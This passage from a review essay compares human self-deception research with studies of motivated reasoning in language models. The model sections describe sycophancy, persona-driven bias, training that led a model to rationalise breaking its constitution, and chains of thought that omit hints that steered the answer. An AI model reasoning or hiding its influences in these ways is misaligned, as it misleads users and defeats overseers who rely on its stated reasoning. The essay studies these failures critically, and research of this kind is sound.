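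It is less clear that they meant "I am paralysed". Doctors and relatives probably talk to these patients about paralysis every day, and someone who sincerely thinks they are all mistaken might still find the word upsetting. As with the skin responses, a reaction to a topic doesn't show what a person believes about it. Healthy people are also a poor comparison group, since they haven't had a stroke or spent weeks discussing one. It would be more useful to compare patients who deny their paralysis with equally disabled patients who admit it.

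The behavioural signs are better evidence, at least that some information about the paralysis affects what patients do. That satisfies part of Gur and Sackeim's definition, but not the requirement that a motive keeps the knowledge from awareness. There are several reasons to doubt that it does:

- *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that anosognosia consistently goes with damage to the right hemisphere, including the parietal and temporoparietal cortex, the insula and the thalamus. A wish to be healthy should be about as strong whichever side of the brain the stroke affects. (Strokes on the left often damage language, so denial may be harder to detect in those patients.)
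- Damage may destroy the mechanism that compares an intended movement with the actual one. A patient who plans to raise his arm and gets no signal that it failed could honestly conclude that he raised it.
- *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* finds that patients are more often unaware of neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, than of paralysis. It suggests that damage to the right hemisphere may make people unaware of its effects in general, however welcome or unwelcome each one is.

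Motives may still contribute. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes one model that combines a failed comparison with emotional factors that make the truth intolerable. But even if a patient's knowledge and denial coexist, the stroke may have separated systems that normally share information. Sam's brain is intact, so evidence that brain damage can separate these systems doesn't show that they are separated in him.

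Lesion maps also can't locate the hidden knowledge. They show which damage tends to go with denial, but the damaged tissue might have been needed to detect the paralysis, become aware of it or talk about it.

### Scanning people as they answer a questionnaire

Tom Farrow and colleagues (2015) studied self-deception by using fMRI to scan 20 healthy people as they answered the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. This questionnaire has separate scales for self-deception and impression management (trying to look good to others). According to *Less Illusion of a Just World in People with Formally Diagnosed Autism*, the self-deception scale has 20 statements, such as "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right". People who agree strongly with these flattering claims score high.

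*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) lists the comparisons that Farrow's group reported. Questions from the self-deception scale produced two peaks of extra activity compared with a control task, and questions from the impression-management scale produced five. The group also examined answers that people gave while faking good or faking bad.

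Meier and colleagues classify the study as instructed deception, in which participants give misleading answers because the researchers asked them to. Someone who fakes an answer about her first impressions knows she is faking it, so she meets neither Gur and Sackeim's criteria for self-deception nor Mele's conditions. Those peaks therefore can't be a signature of self-deception, wherever they lie. The contrast shows how the brain responds to one set of questions under these instructions.

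Using the questionnaire without instructions to fake would help, but it still wouldn't isolate self-deception. A woman might agree that her first impressions are usually right because she is flattering herself, because she wants to impress the researcher, or because she is a good judge of people. Her answer is the same in each case. Differences in brain activity between the two scales could also come from their subject matter, since thinking about your own judgement is different from thinking about how you treat other people.

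### Tasks that let people overrate themselves

Newer experiments get closer to Mele's idea of self-deception by giving people evidence about themselves and a chance to misread it. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, participants took four general-knowledge tests and predicted their scores on the last three. Some had an answer key for the first test. The researchers expected these people to use the key to score well, and then to predict high scores on later tests that had no key.

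Unlike a personality questionnaire, this task produces a prediction that researchers can check. Repeating the tests also shows whether people correct their predictions as their real scores come in, as they should if they made an honest mistake about their ability. But people could make the initial mistake without wanting to be clever. Suppose a participant knows 5 of 10 answers and gets 9 right with the answer key. Reading an answer can make it seem as if she knew it all along, so she might think she would have got 7 without help, and predict 7 next time. Or she might know that she would have got 5 and predict 7 to hide the cheating.

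In each of these three explanations, the bias occurs at a different stage. If she honestly misremembers what she knew, she has lost the evidence about her ability or never encoded it. If she remembers looking up four answers but ignores this because she wants to be clever, the bias is in readout. If she is covering up, the bias is in her report. Paying people for accurate predictions would reduce their reason to cover up, and asking them to mark which answers they had looked up would test whether they still had the evidence.

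*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* tries to separate self-deception from deliberate deception by creating a group for each and a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 90 students to the three groups and had usable data from 83. They expected the deceivers to have the highest mental load and the self-deceivers to have less, on the theory that someone who believes her own claim no longer has to keep track of the truth. A difference in load would fit that theory but wouldn't show that the students in the self-deception group were deceiving themselves, because a lie can also become easier if the circumstances make it more believable.

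Researchers have also returned to measuring skin responses, with the same problem of interpretation. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* reports that after uncertain feedback, people's skin responses and behaviour had some features of deception. The researchers speculate that participants may have been knowingly telling a "partial lie" or may have been deceiving themselves, but their data don't distinguish the two.

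The meaning of "self-deception" also varies between experiments. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* defines it as a positive belief about yourself that persists despite specific evidence against it. This definition is close to Mele's account and doesn't require a hidden belief. Experiments that use such a definition can test biased belief well, but finding self-deception in this sense doesn't support Gur and Sackeim's account.

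### Lies that the experimenter can check

Deliberate lying is much easier to study in a scanner than self-deception, because researchers can make sure a participant knows the truth and check whether she says it. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, used a mock theft. Participants searched two rooms, took either a memory stick or a pair of earphones from one, and then faced an interrogation in the scanner. They could keep the object if the interrogator failed to catch them.

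If asked whether they took the earphones from the red room, a thief who did and a thief who took something else would both answer "no". The two cases differ only in that the first thief knows the answer is false. Studies of self-deception rarely have such a good comparison.

The 17 people in the analysis had more activity in the right amygdala and two other regions when they lied. In the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus, lying increased activity only when they thought a lie detector was switched on. The lie detector was fake. So part of the response to lying depended on whether people thought they might be caught. A sincere self-deceiver wouldn't have this worry and might lack that part of the response, even if she had a hidden belief.

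Meier and colleagues combined 45 fMRI studies of deception. Deceptive behaviour was associated with more activity in seven regions: the insula, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal gyrus on both sides, and the left superior frontal gyrus. These regions also have other functions. An earlier meta-analysis they describe found that 10 of 13 regions associated with lying were also associated with working memory, inhibiting responses or switching between tasks. Inferring a lie from activity in these regions would be another reverse inference, and inferring self-deception would be a weaker one.

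In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (2015), Volz, Vogeley and colleagues scanned people playing a game in which true statements could also deceive. The player in the scanner saw how much money she and another person would each receive from a red option and a blue one, then told him which was more profitable for him. He saw only her message and made the choice. Sometimes she told the truth because she expected him not to believe it. The right temporoparietal junction, which researchers link with thinking about other people's beliefs, was more active both when players lied and when they deceived with the truth.

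Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (*Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, 2020) repeated the game and analysed data from 23 people. They found the same effect in the right temporoparietal junction, but didn't replicate all of the other results. For example, Volz's group had found more activity on both sides of the brain when people deceived with the truth than when they lied, but Zheltyakova's group found this only on the left.

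The region therefore seems to respond to the intention to mislead someone, whether or not what the player says is false. When Sam decides alone that his wife is faithful, he isn't trying to influence anyone else's beliefs, so an inactive temporoparietal junction would be very weak evidence about whether he had a hidden belief. If it were active, he might just be thinking about what Sally wants.

### Decoding a belief that someone denies

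These imaging studies in healthy people compared the strength of brain activity between conditions. None of them decoded what participants believed, so none can count as having found a hidden true belief.

Gur and Sackeim's voice task would be a good starting point for such a study, because the researcher always knows whose voice is playing. Researchers could train a classifier to distinguish a person's own voice from other voices, using trials where she identifies them correctly, and then apply it to trials where she denies that her own voice is hers. The other voices would have to include friends' voices, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting familiarity. Paying participants for correct answers would discourage lying.

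Suppose she has only one feeling of familiarity and denies her own voice when that feeling is weak. With the invented numbers from earlier, the feeling would average about 0.5 for recordings of her own voice that she denies, 2.3 for those she claims, and −0.3 for a stranger's voice that she correctly rejects. A classifier that tracked the feeling would therefore place the denied recordings closer to the stranger's voice than to the claimed ones. If she has instead fully recognised her voice without being aware of it, the denied recordings should look almost like the claimed ones.

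That result would still show only encoding. Auditory areas might encode the sound of her own voice without her forming any belief about who is speaking. To support Gur and Sackeim, the researchers would need to show that the information affected something else she did, and that a randomly assigned motive, such as one created by participants' success or failure, changed how often participants became aware of the information.

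Failing to find hidden beliefs about voices wouldn't settle the matter for Sam either. One of Mele's commentators suggests that people deceive themselves on purpose mostly when they face very upsetting evidence. His example is an eight-year-old who covers his ears and runs from the room as his brother tells him that his rabbit has died. Researchers can't ethically give volunteers news like that, and the commentator doubts that people who have just received it in real life would be willing to report what they were thinking, or would report it reliably.

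## What can stand in for a motive in a language model

Researchers who study motivated reasoning in people can usually assume the motive. Partisans want their candidate to look honest, Leong's participants wanted a 40-cent bonus, and nearly everyone hopes to avoid Alzheimer's disease. A language model has no candidate, bonus or health to worry about, so researchers who want to repeat these studies on one need a substitute for the motive. They have tried giving the model an identity in the prompt, instructing it to pursue a goal, and rewarding it during training.

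If one of these biases a model's answers, there are at least three ways to read the result:

- The model wants something. An internal state steers it towards an outcome, and it would find another way to that outcome if the usual one were closed.
- The model imitates people who want something. It learned from text that such people wrote, and it continues the prompt as one of them would.
- The model treats the cue as information, either about what is true or about what the user is asking for.

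On the third reading, which is easy to overlook, a voter can follow her party without any wish to agree with it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill serves her values, and knows that her party backs 80% of the bills that do and 30% of those that don't. When she hears that her party backs this one, she should raise her estimate to 73%. A model could make the same inference without any wish to agree.

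### An assigned identity

The simplest method is to assign the model a persona, as Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) did in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. Pate and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that traits such as political affiliation and gender affect how models perform on tasks.

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to four models that are now several generations old, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and ethics. They mostly studied a 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose scores were on average 33% lower when it was told it was a physically disabled person than when it was given an able-bodied persona. As a Trump supporter, it scored 27% lower on moral questions than as an Obama supporter. It also declined a chemistry question on the grounds that, as a Trump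 supporter, it was not "well-versed in the topic of transition metals".

The errors that models make when given a persona follow stereotypes about what people know, which is good evidence that the models are imitating. Loyalty to Donald Trump doesn't give people a reason to be wrong about transition metals, and disabled people don't want to fail at maths. The prompts also encouraged imitation, and one included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

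Attempts to remove the bias also suggest that it comes from a stereotype rather than a motive. Gupta and colleagues told the model not to refuse questions, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any other human. None of these instructions helped much, and the last one widened the gap between an atheist and a religious persona. Adding relevant expertise did help, for example by changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal questions. Qualifying as a lawyer might dispel a stereotype about what someone knows, but it wouldn't remove that person's wish for a particular conclusion.

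These tests mostly had no answer that a persona would prefer. Content moderation comes closer to the partisan studies because political groups can be the targets of abuse. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, selected 400 politically extreme personas for each of six open models and asked the models to label harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed (from 80.8% to 81.3% in one model), but the personas labeled content harmful at different rates. The largest text model flagged 36.7% of posts when given libertarian-left personas and 31.5% when given authoritarian-right ones. Personas also agreed more with others from their own part of the political spectrum, especially in larger models.

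The researchers then used 688 abusive Reddit posts about political groups such as communists and conservatives. The personas tended to defend their own perspective and play down harm in opposing views. This looks much like partisan bias, although the effect may depend on political content. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found that political personas made very little difference to how a model classified hateful content in images and text, even when the persona's politics were emphasised.

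However, a model that was only predicting what a partisan would say should also defend the partisan's side. To tell role-play from bias, researchers could let the model answer in character, then ask it to drop the role and say what the evidence supports. If it immediately gives the unbiased answer, it was probably playing the role. If the bias remains, the role has affected more than the in-character answer, though the model may just be staying consistent with what it has already written.

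Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models to comment on invented news stories that contained evidence for both left and right. Other models scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers gave five of the models political personas and sometimes also told them the user's identity or opinion. The persona explained about 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' scores, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion shifted those scores.

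A committed partisan should be harder to move away from her own side than towards it. Fu and colleagues instead found that the persona and the user's cues had mostly additive effects, so the persona acted rather like the starting point in a drift-diffusion model. But a user's opinion is weak evidence about a policy, and a persona might still affect how a model weighs stronger evidence.

They also tested 13 models without personas. All 13 shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Two other results are evidence against a general wish to agree with the user, which should have made the models most sensitive to identity sensitive to stated opinions too. The models that shifted most in response to an identity tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76), and one model, Kimi K2.5, moved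 away from the opinions users expressed. The prompt had asked for an analysis for a user with a particular background, so a model could reasonably treat that background as information about what to write.

### An instruction to take a side or be accurate

A prompt can also give the model a goal directly. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked two models to summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, either with no role or as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. Summaries written in the role of a partisan lawyer left out more facts. Three annotators with Swiss legal training judged every defence summary by one of the models, OpenAI's o1, favourable to the defence, compared with under 20% of its prosecution summaries.

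Cho and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but the prompts told the model playing the defence lawyer to summarise the arguments supporting the client and refute likely counterarguments. A model that did so was following instructions. The prosecutor's prompt asked for both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law requires.

The measure of selective omission also gives little evidence that the defence role distorted the choice of facts. This measure is the share of favourable facts that a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones. For the defence lawyer, the difference was 1 or 4 percentage points, depending on which model did the scoring. Without any role, it was about 5 points in favour of the defence. The annotators may therefore have been responding more to how the summaries were argued than to which facts they left out.

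Pate and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. They used the indirect instructions and cues that work on people, and in the main experiment they gave the models no persona. They reran four American studies published between 2013 and 2016:

| Topic | What the original experimenters varied |
|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Whether people expected to justify their opinion or their party affiliation, and which parties backed the law |
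| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Whether the scientific information was politicised, and whether a warning, correction or appeal to accuracy came with it |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | How polarised the parties were, and how strong the arguments were |
| A tax cut and an education bill | Polarisation, party endorsements and personal importance |

They tested ten models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. Each model answered the original questions about 3,600 times in total. The researchers then averaged the answers in each experimental condition and compared the models' averages with those of the human participants, using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

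$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that people and the model put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. If they agree on 75 pairs out of 100, tau is 0.5.

Only three models gave enough answers in all four studies. Their correlations with people's support for the policies were:

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and DREAM Act | Tax and education |
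|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Only three of these twelve correlations were statistically significant: GPT-4o mini's for the energy law, and Qwen's for drilling and the DREAM Act. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. Asking the models to explain their answers didn't change this, and neither did giving some of them realistic demographic profiles that included a political party. The researchers tried the profiles only on the study of fracking and nanotubes.

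The results are evidence against a simple kind of imitation. The models learned from a great deal of text by people with party loyalties, and Pate and colleagues note that some models may have seen these policies in training, yet they didn't reproduce the pattern. The results are weaker evidence on whether a model can have a motive, because a warning that you will have to justify your party affiliation works on people by reminding them of a loyalty they already have, and a model without a persona may have no such loyalty.

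Another problem is that the correlation in the second and fourth studies compares levels of support across two topics. A model that favoured fracking more than people did could score badly even if politicised information moved its support in the same direction as theirs. The models also supported the technology in nearly every condition of the second study, which left little variation to compare.

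Refusals are another difficulty, because if a manipulation changes whether a model answers, the remaining answers may misrepresent its effect. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt encouraged a directional goal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when it encouraged no goal. Asking for explanations greatly reduced these refusals.

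Pate and colleagues also criticise how the models judged arguments. In the two studies that asked for ratings, people's opinions correlated with their ratings of the arguments on each side at 0.79 and 0.90, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. The researchers treat the models' lower correlations as a sign of inconsistency, which is probably right, since many models also failed to rate strong arguments above weak ones. However, people who have already chosen a side tend to rate its arguments as stronger, so motivated reasoning could partly explain the high human correlations.

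Researchers could test whether a model uses an instruction or endorsement as information by varying how informative it is. If a prompt says that a coin toss decided which party would back the bill, the endorsement should no longer affect the answers of a model that was treating it as evidence. If it still does, the effect would need another explanation, such as the model imitating loyal voters.

### A reward during training

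Identities and instructions are both part of the prompt, and disappear with it. A reward during training changes the model itself. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it in one of five ways:

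- for complying with harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank
- for recommending a safe option over a gamble, or the gamble over the safe option
- for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one, or the delayed one over the immediate one

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers trained it on the best and the worst. After each of ten training rounds, they gave it new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what they had rewarded. For example, the model trained to comply with harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the risks.

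Over the ten rounds, the models increasingly broke the constitution and wrote reasoning that made this look acceptable. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by angering people and so raising awareness of racism. Another had to follow principles favouring long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year".

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and its ratings rose with training. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and was within a point of Gemini on 46 of them. So the ratings were fairly consistent, but Gemini could see the constitution and may have given higher scores partly because the model being trained was breaking it.

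This is the closest of the three candidates to a standing motive. The bias carries over to questions the model hasn't seen and persists when the prompt asks for the opposite. No cue at test time favours the rewarded answer, so the model can't be treating such a cue as information. The researchers could also reverse the bias by starting from the same model and rewarding caution in one run and risk in another. As with Leong's bets, preferences from before the experiment then can't explain both results.

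The reasoning also resembles a case made to persuade Kunda's dispassionate observer. Howe and Carroll used such an observer, a copy of Llama without the extra training, to check whether answers followed the constitution. As training went on, the reasoning more often led this copy to approve answers that it flagged as violations when given the answers alone. Gemini made this mistake much less often, on at most 2 of about 60 questions.

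But a training reward differs from a wish in important ways. Howe and Carroll rewarded the model for *giving* an answer, which Leong's design avoided and Wolf's did not. Wolf's participants favoured the better-paid answer without any sign that they saw the dots differently, and the model may likewise have learned a habit of recommending the safe option. When the prompt then requires it to discuss a constitution, it has to connect the constitution to that recommendation. In that case, the reward would explain which option the model favours, and it would justify the choice by imitating the many human rationalisations in its training data.

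The prompt made this more likely because, in every setting except the one with harmful requests, it had the model state what it thought the correct answer was before working through the constitution. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model simply to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often, although in most settings obedience still declined with training.

Training might also have changed what the model believes. After seeing over 200 questions on which the safe option was always right, it could have concluded that safe options are better for users, which would be a prior and not a wish. The questions about gambles offer a way to check, because the gamble sometimes has the higher expected value and sometimes the lower. Researchers could ask the trained model to estimate that value, both on its own and while it is justifying a recommendation:

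| Estimates when asked alone | Estimates when justifying the rewarded option | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Training changed its beliefs |
| Accurate | Accurate | It has a habit or preference, but doesn't distort the facts |
| Accurate | Biased | It distorts the facts when they get in the way |

The last pattern would be the most like motivated reasoning in people, but it wouldn't rule out imitation, because a model could have learned from people to slightly distort the numbers when defending a choice. Evidence that a model wants something would have to include behaviour that neither the training nor human examples directly taught, such as looking up only the information likely to favour the rewarded option, and stopping this selective search when told that the recommendation would have no effect.

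Howe and Carroll tested one small model and ran each experiment once, so they give no error bars. They think the result should extend to other models, but acknowledge that no serious developer would train entirely on data that conflicts with its own rules. Whether a small amount of such data would have a similar effect is unknown.

### Whether to call it "motivated"

The best reason to call a model's reasoning "motivated" is that the word describes something other terms miss. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll point out that this is a separate question from whether the reasoning is motivated. A model could accurately write out reasoning that was slanted from the start, just as Kunda's student sincerely reports the successes she remembers. "Biased" doesn't capture it either, since a model can be biased without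 working towards any particular conclusion. Psychologists can only infer people's wishes from what changes when they change the incentives, so it would be unfair to demand more direct evidence from a model.

The main reason not to call a model's reasoning "motivated" is that the usual definition includes a desired outcome, which these experiments haven't established. The word also makes different results look comparable. Pate and colleagues contrast their negative result with the positive results of Dash's and Cho's groups, and suggest that any motivation in a model may depend on its persona. But Cho's models had explicit orders to argue for a client, while Pate's had only hints that they might need to defend themselves. Explicit orders would be expected to have more effect than hints, so the difference in results is weak evidence about motives.

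"Role-following" usually describes personas and instructions more accurately than "motivated" does. "Motivated" is easier to defend for Howe and Carroll's models, as long as it refers to the pattern of reasoning and leaves open whether a wish lies behind it.

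## What probes find when a prompt favours an answer

Personas, instructions and training rewards change several things about a model at once. A simpler method is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that one of the options is correct. If it answers A without the hint and B with a hint for B, the hint probably changed its answer. This is hard to do with people, who remember the first question, but a model asked afresh doesn't remember it. Researchers know which answer the hint favours, though the hint may act as information rather than as a motive.

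Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this paired-prompt design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added cues to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their chains of thought didn't mention them.

Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

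Young then used the same six types of hint on 12 open reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the rates depend a lot on how researchers count. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their output, but final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

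A model can also use a hint in its reasoning without mentioning it, so a reader may see a bad step but not what prompted it. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the reasoning makes the hinted answer look right by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must obstruct.

### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for the influence of hints in the residual stream. They used three open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and questions from four benchmarks, covering academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), algebra (AQuA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). For each question they hinted at every option in turn, in one of three ways:

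- A sycophancy hint told the model that an expert favoured the option.
- A consistency hint put the option into an earlier reply, as if the model had already chosen it.
- A metadata hint marked the option as correct in a tag.

They labelled each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the plain question. If that answer was A, the labels would be:

| Hint points to | Answer with the hint | Label |
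|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated |
| B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

"Motivated" here means only that the model switched to the hinted option. An uncertain model might switch after any change to the prompt, but if it switched at random on a four-option question, it would land on one of the two unhinted alternatives twice as often as on the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that switches to unhinted options were uncommon, so the hints did pull the models towards particular answers. Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models switched least on algebra and most on common-sense questions.

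Anyone can identify a resistant answer by comparing it with the hint. Motivated and aligned answers are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the model gives the hinted answer and its reasoning supports that answer. To separate them, the researchers trained a probe called a recursive feature machine. It scores a new activation vector *x* by comparing it with labelled vectors *x′* from the training set, and the most similar ones count for most:

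$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

The square root is the distance between the two vectors, and *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *L* is 10, a training example at distance 10 has a similarity of 0.37 and one at distance 30 has a similarity of 0.05. The matrix *M* starts by weighting all directions equally. After each round of training, the method adjusts *M* so that differences along the directions that most affect the prediction count for more. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds. The method mostly beat a linear probe, although a linear probe did better on Llama after the reasoning.

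For sycophancy and metadata hints, the researchers excluded every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't filter the responses to consistency hints.

The probe separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 before the models had written any reasoning. It separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole response. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin in Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one in Llama.

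This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the same type of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions and a description of the hint. A larger model, or a text classifier trained on the same examples, might have done better, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning text lacked the information.

### What the probe might be detecting

A probe could achieve these scores without detecting any influence of the hint. Models probably follow hints more often on questions they find difficult, and activations may well carry signs of difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 50 hard and 50 easy questions with four options each. When a hint disagrees with the model's own answer, the model follows it 60% of the time on hard questions and 10% of the time on easy ones. When the hint agrees, the model keeps its answer. Hinting at every option gives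 400 responses:

| Label | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 90 | 15 |
| Aligned | 50 | 50 |
| Resistant | 60 | 135 |

A probe that detected only whether a question was hard would separate motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.74, in the middle of the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin report. It would separate them from aligned cases with an AUC of 0.68. A probe that detected only uncertainty about the answer could have the same effect.

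Comparing responses to the same question would remove this problem, because the question is equally difficult whichever answer the hint favours. If the model answers A without a hint, and a probe still gives a higher score when the hint favours B than when it favours A, the probe would have to be using some mismatch between the hint and the rest of the question. The researchers hinted at every option, so their data should allow this comparison, but their AUCs pool different questions.

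Activations can carry a provisional answer before a model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that linear probes at this stage predicted models' final answers with AUCs between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of four sets of questions. On the fourth, which tested logical deduction, the AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning helped the models most on those questions, so they probably worked out more of the answer while writing. A probe for motivated reasoning could therefore be comparing the hint with a provisional answer on some tasks, but there may be little to compare it with on others.

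The probe might also detect whether the hinted answer is correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested ways to detect chains of thought that human annotators had judged unfaithful. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the final answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70. None of the specialised text measures did better, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.78.

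Correctness could matter even more in the paired-prompt design. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right on its own. Hints that agree with its answers are correct 70% of the time. Of the 300 hints that disagree, three per question, 30 are correct, or 10%. If the model is equally likely to follow any disagreeing hint, a probe that detected only whether the hinted answer was correct would separate motivated from aligned cases with an AUC of 0.80.

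That would be a much more interesting result than detecting difficulty, because the activations would then encode that the answer was wrong while the model was giving it. We can't tell from the published AUCs which of these the probe detected. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probe uses and whether those features help cause motivated answers.

### Where the hint goes during the reasoning

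In another test, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, accuracy was above 86% in Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 20% or 25%. Accuracy in Llama was lower but still well above chance. The probes worked well even when the model had rejected the hint, so the activations at that point can encode a hint that the model doesn't follow.

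Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked probe accuracy over the course of the reasoning in one case, where Qwen answered MMLU questions with a hint from an expert. In layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

That is plausible, but the low accuracy in the middle doesn't mean that the hint had stopped affecting the reasoning, because the hint is still in the prompt and a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens at any later point. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a line of verse that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active only at the line break before that line, and changing them affected the final word only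 when the change was made there. A probe reading the words in between could have missed a plan that still determined how the line ended.

Decoding the hint also doesn't show whether the model encoded the evidence against it. If a scanner detected that the supporter wanted her politician to be honest, we still wouldn't know whether she had registered his vote in September. To find out whether the model encoded the evidence against the hint, researchers have to decode that evidence itself, or the answer it supports.

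### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In a multiple-choice test, the model often has to remember or calculate the evidence against a hint, and it may never do so if it starts from the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer suggested in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the sale price of an 80-dollar coat and suggests 60 dollars. A model working backwards would write that the discount is 25% because that gives 60, instead of working out the discount first.

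To trace a case like this, the researchers build a replacement model that approximates the original using features that are easier to interpret. They then graph how these features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. In a simpler case, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

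This is better evidence about readout than a successful probe, because it can show that information affected the answer. It doesn't show how often models work backwards from a suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the published cases from those successes.

A model that works backwards from the favoured answer might have no contrary evidence to set aside, because it never calculated the correct answer. The human studies mostly avoid this problem by showing people the evidence, such as a disc on one side of a line or a base rate of 30%. With language models, researchers first need to check that the model can find the correct answer, and then check whether it still does so when the prompt favours a different one.

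### Whether a preference for the correct answer ever forms

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the correct answer layer by layer in seven open models. They gave the models MMLU questions with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Agreeing with users at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy.

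Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and converts it into answer probabilities as if the model had stopped there. They then scored each option by its position between the least and most favoured options:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit for option *x*, its score before conversion to probabilities. If the four logits are 5, 4, 2 and 1, the second option gets 0.75. It also gets 0.75 if they are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, although the model's preferences are then much weaker. The measure therefore shows the order of the options and their relative spacing, but not the model's confidence.

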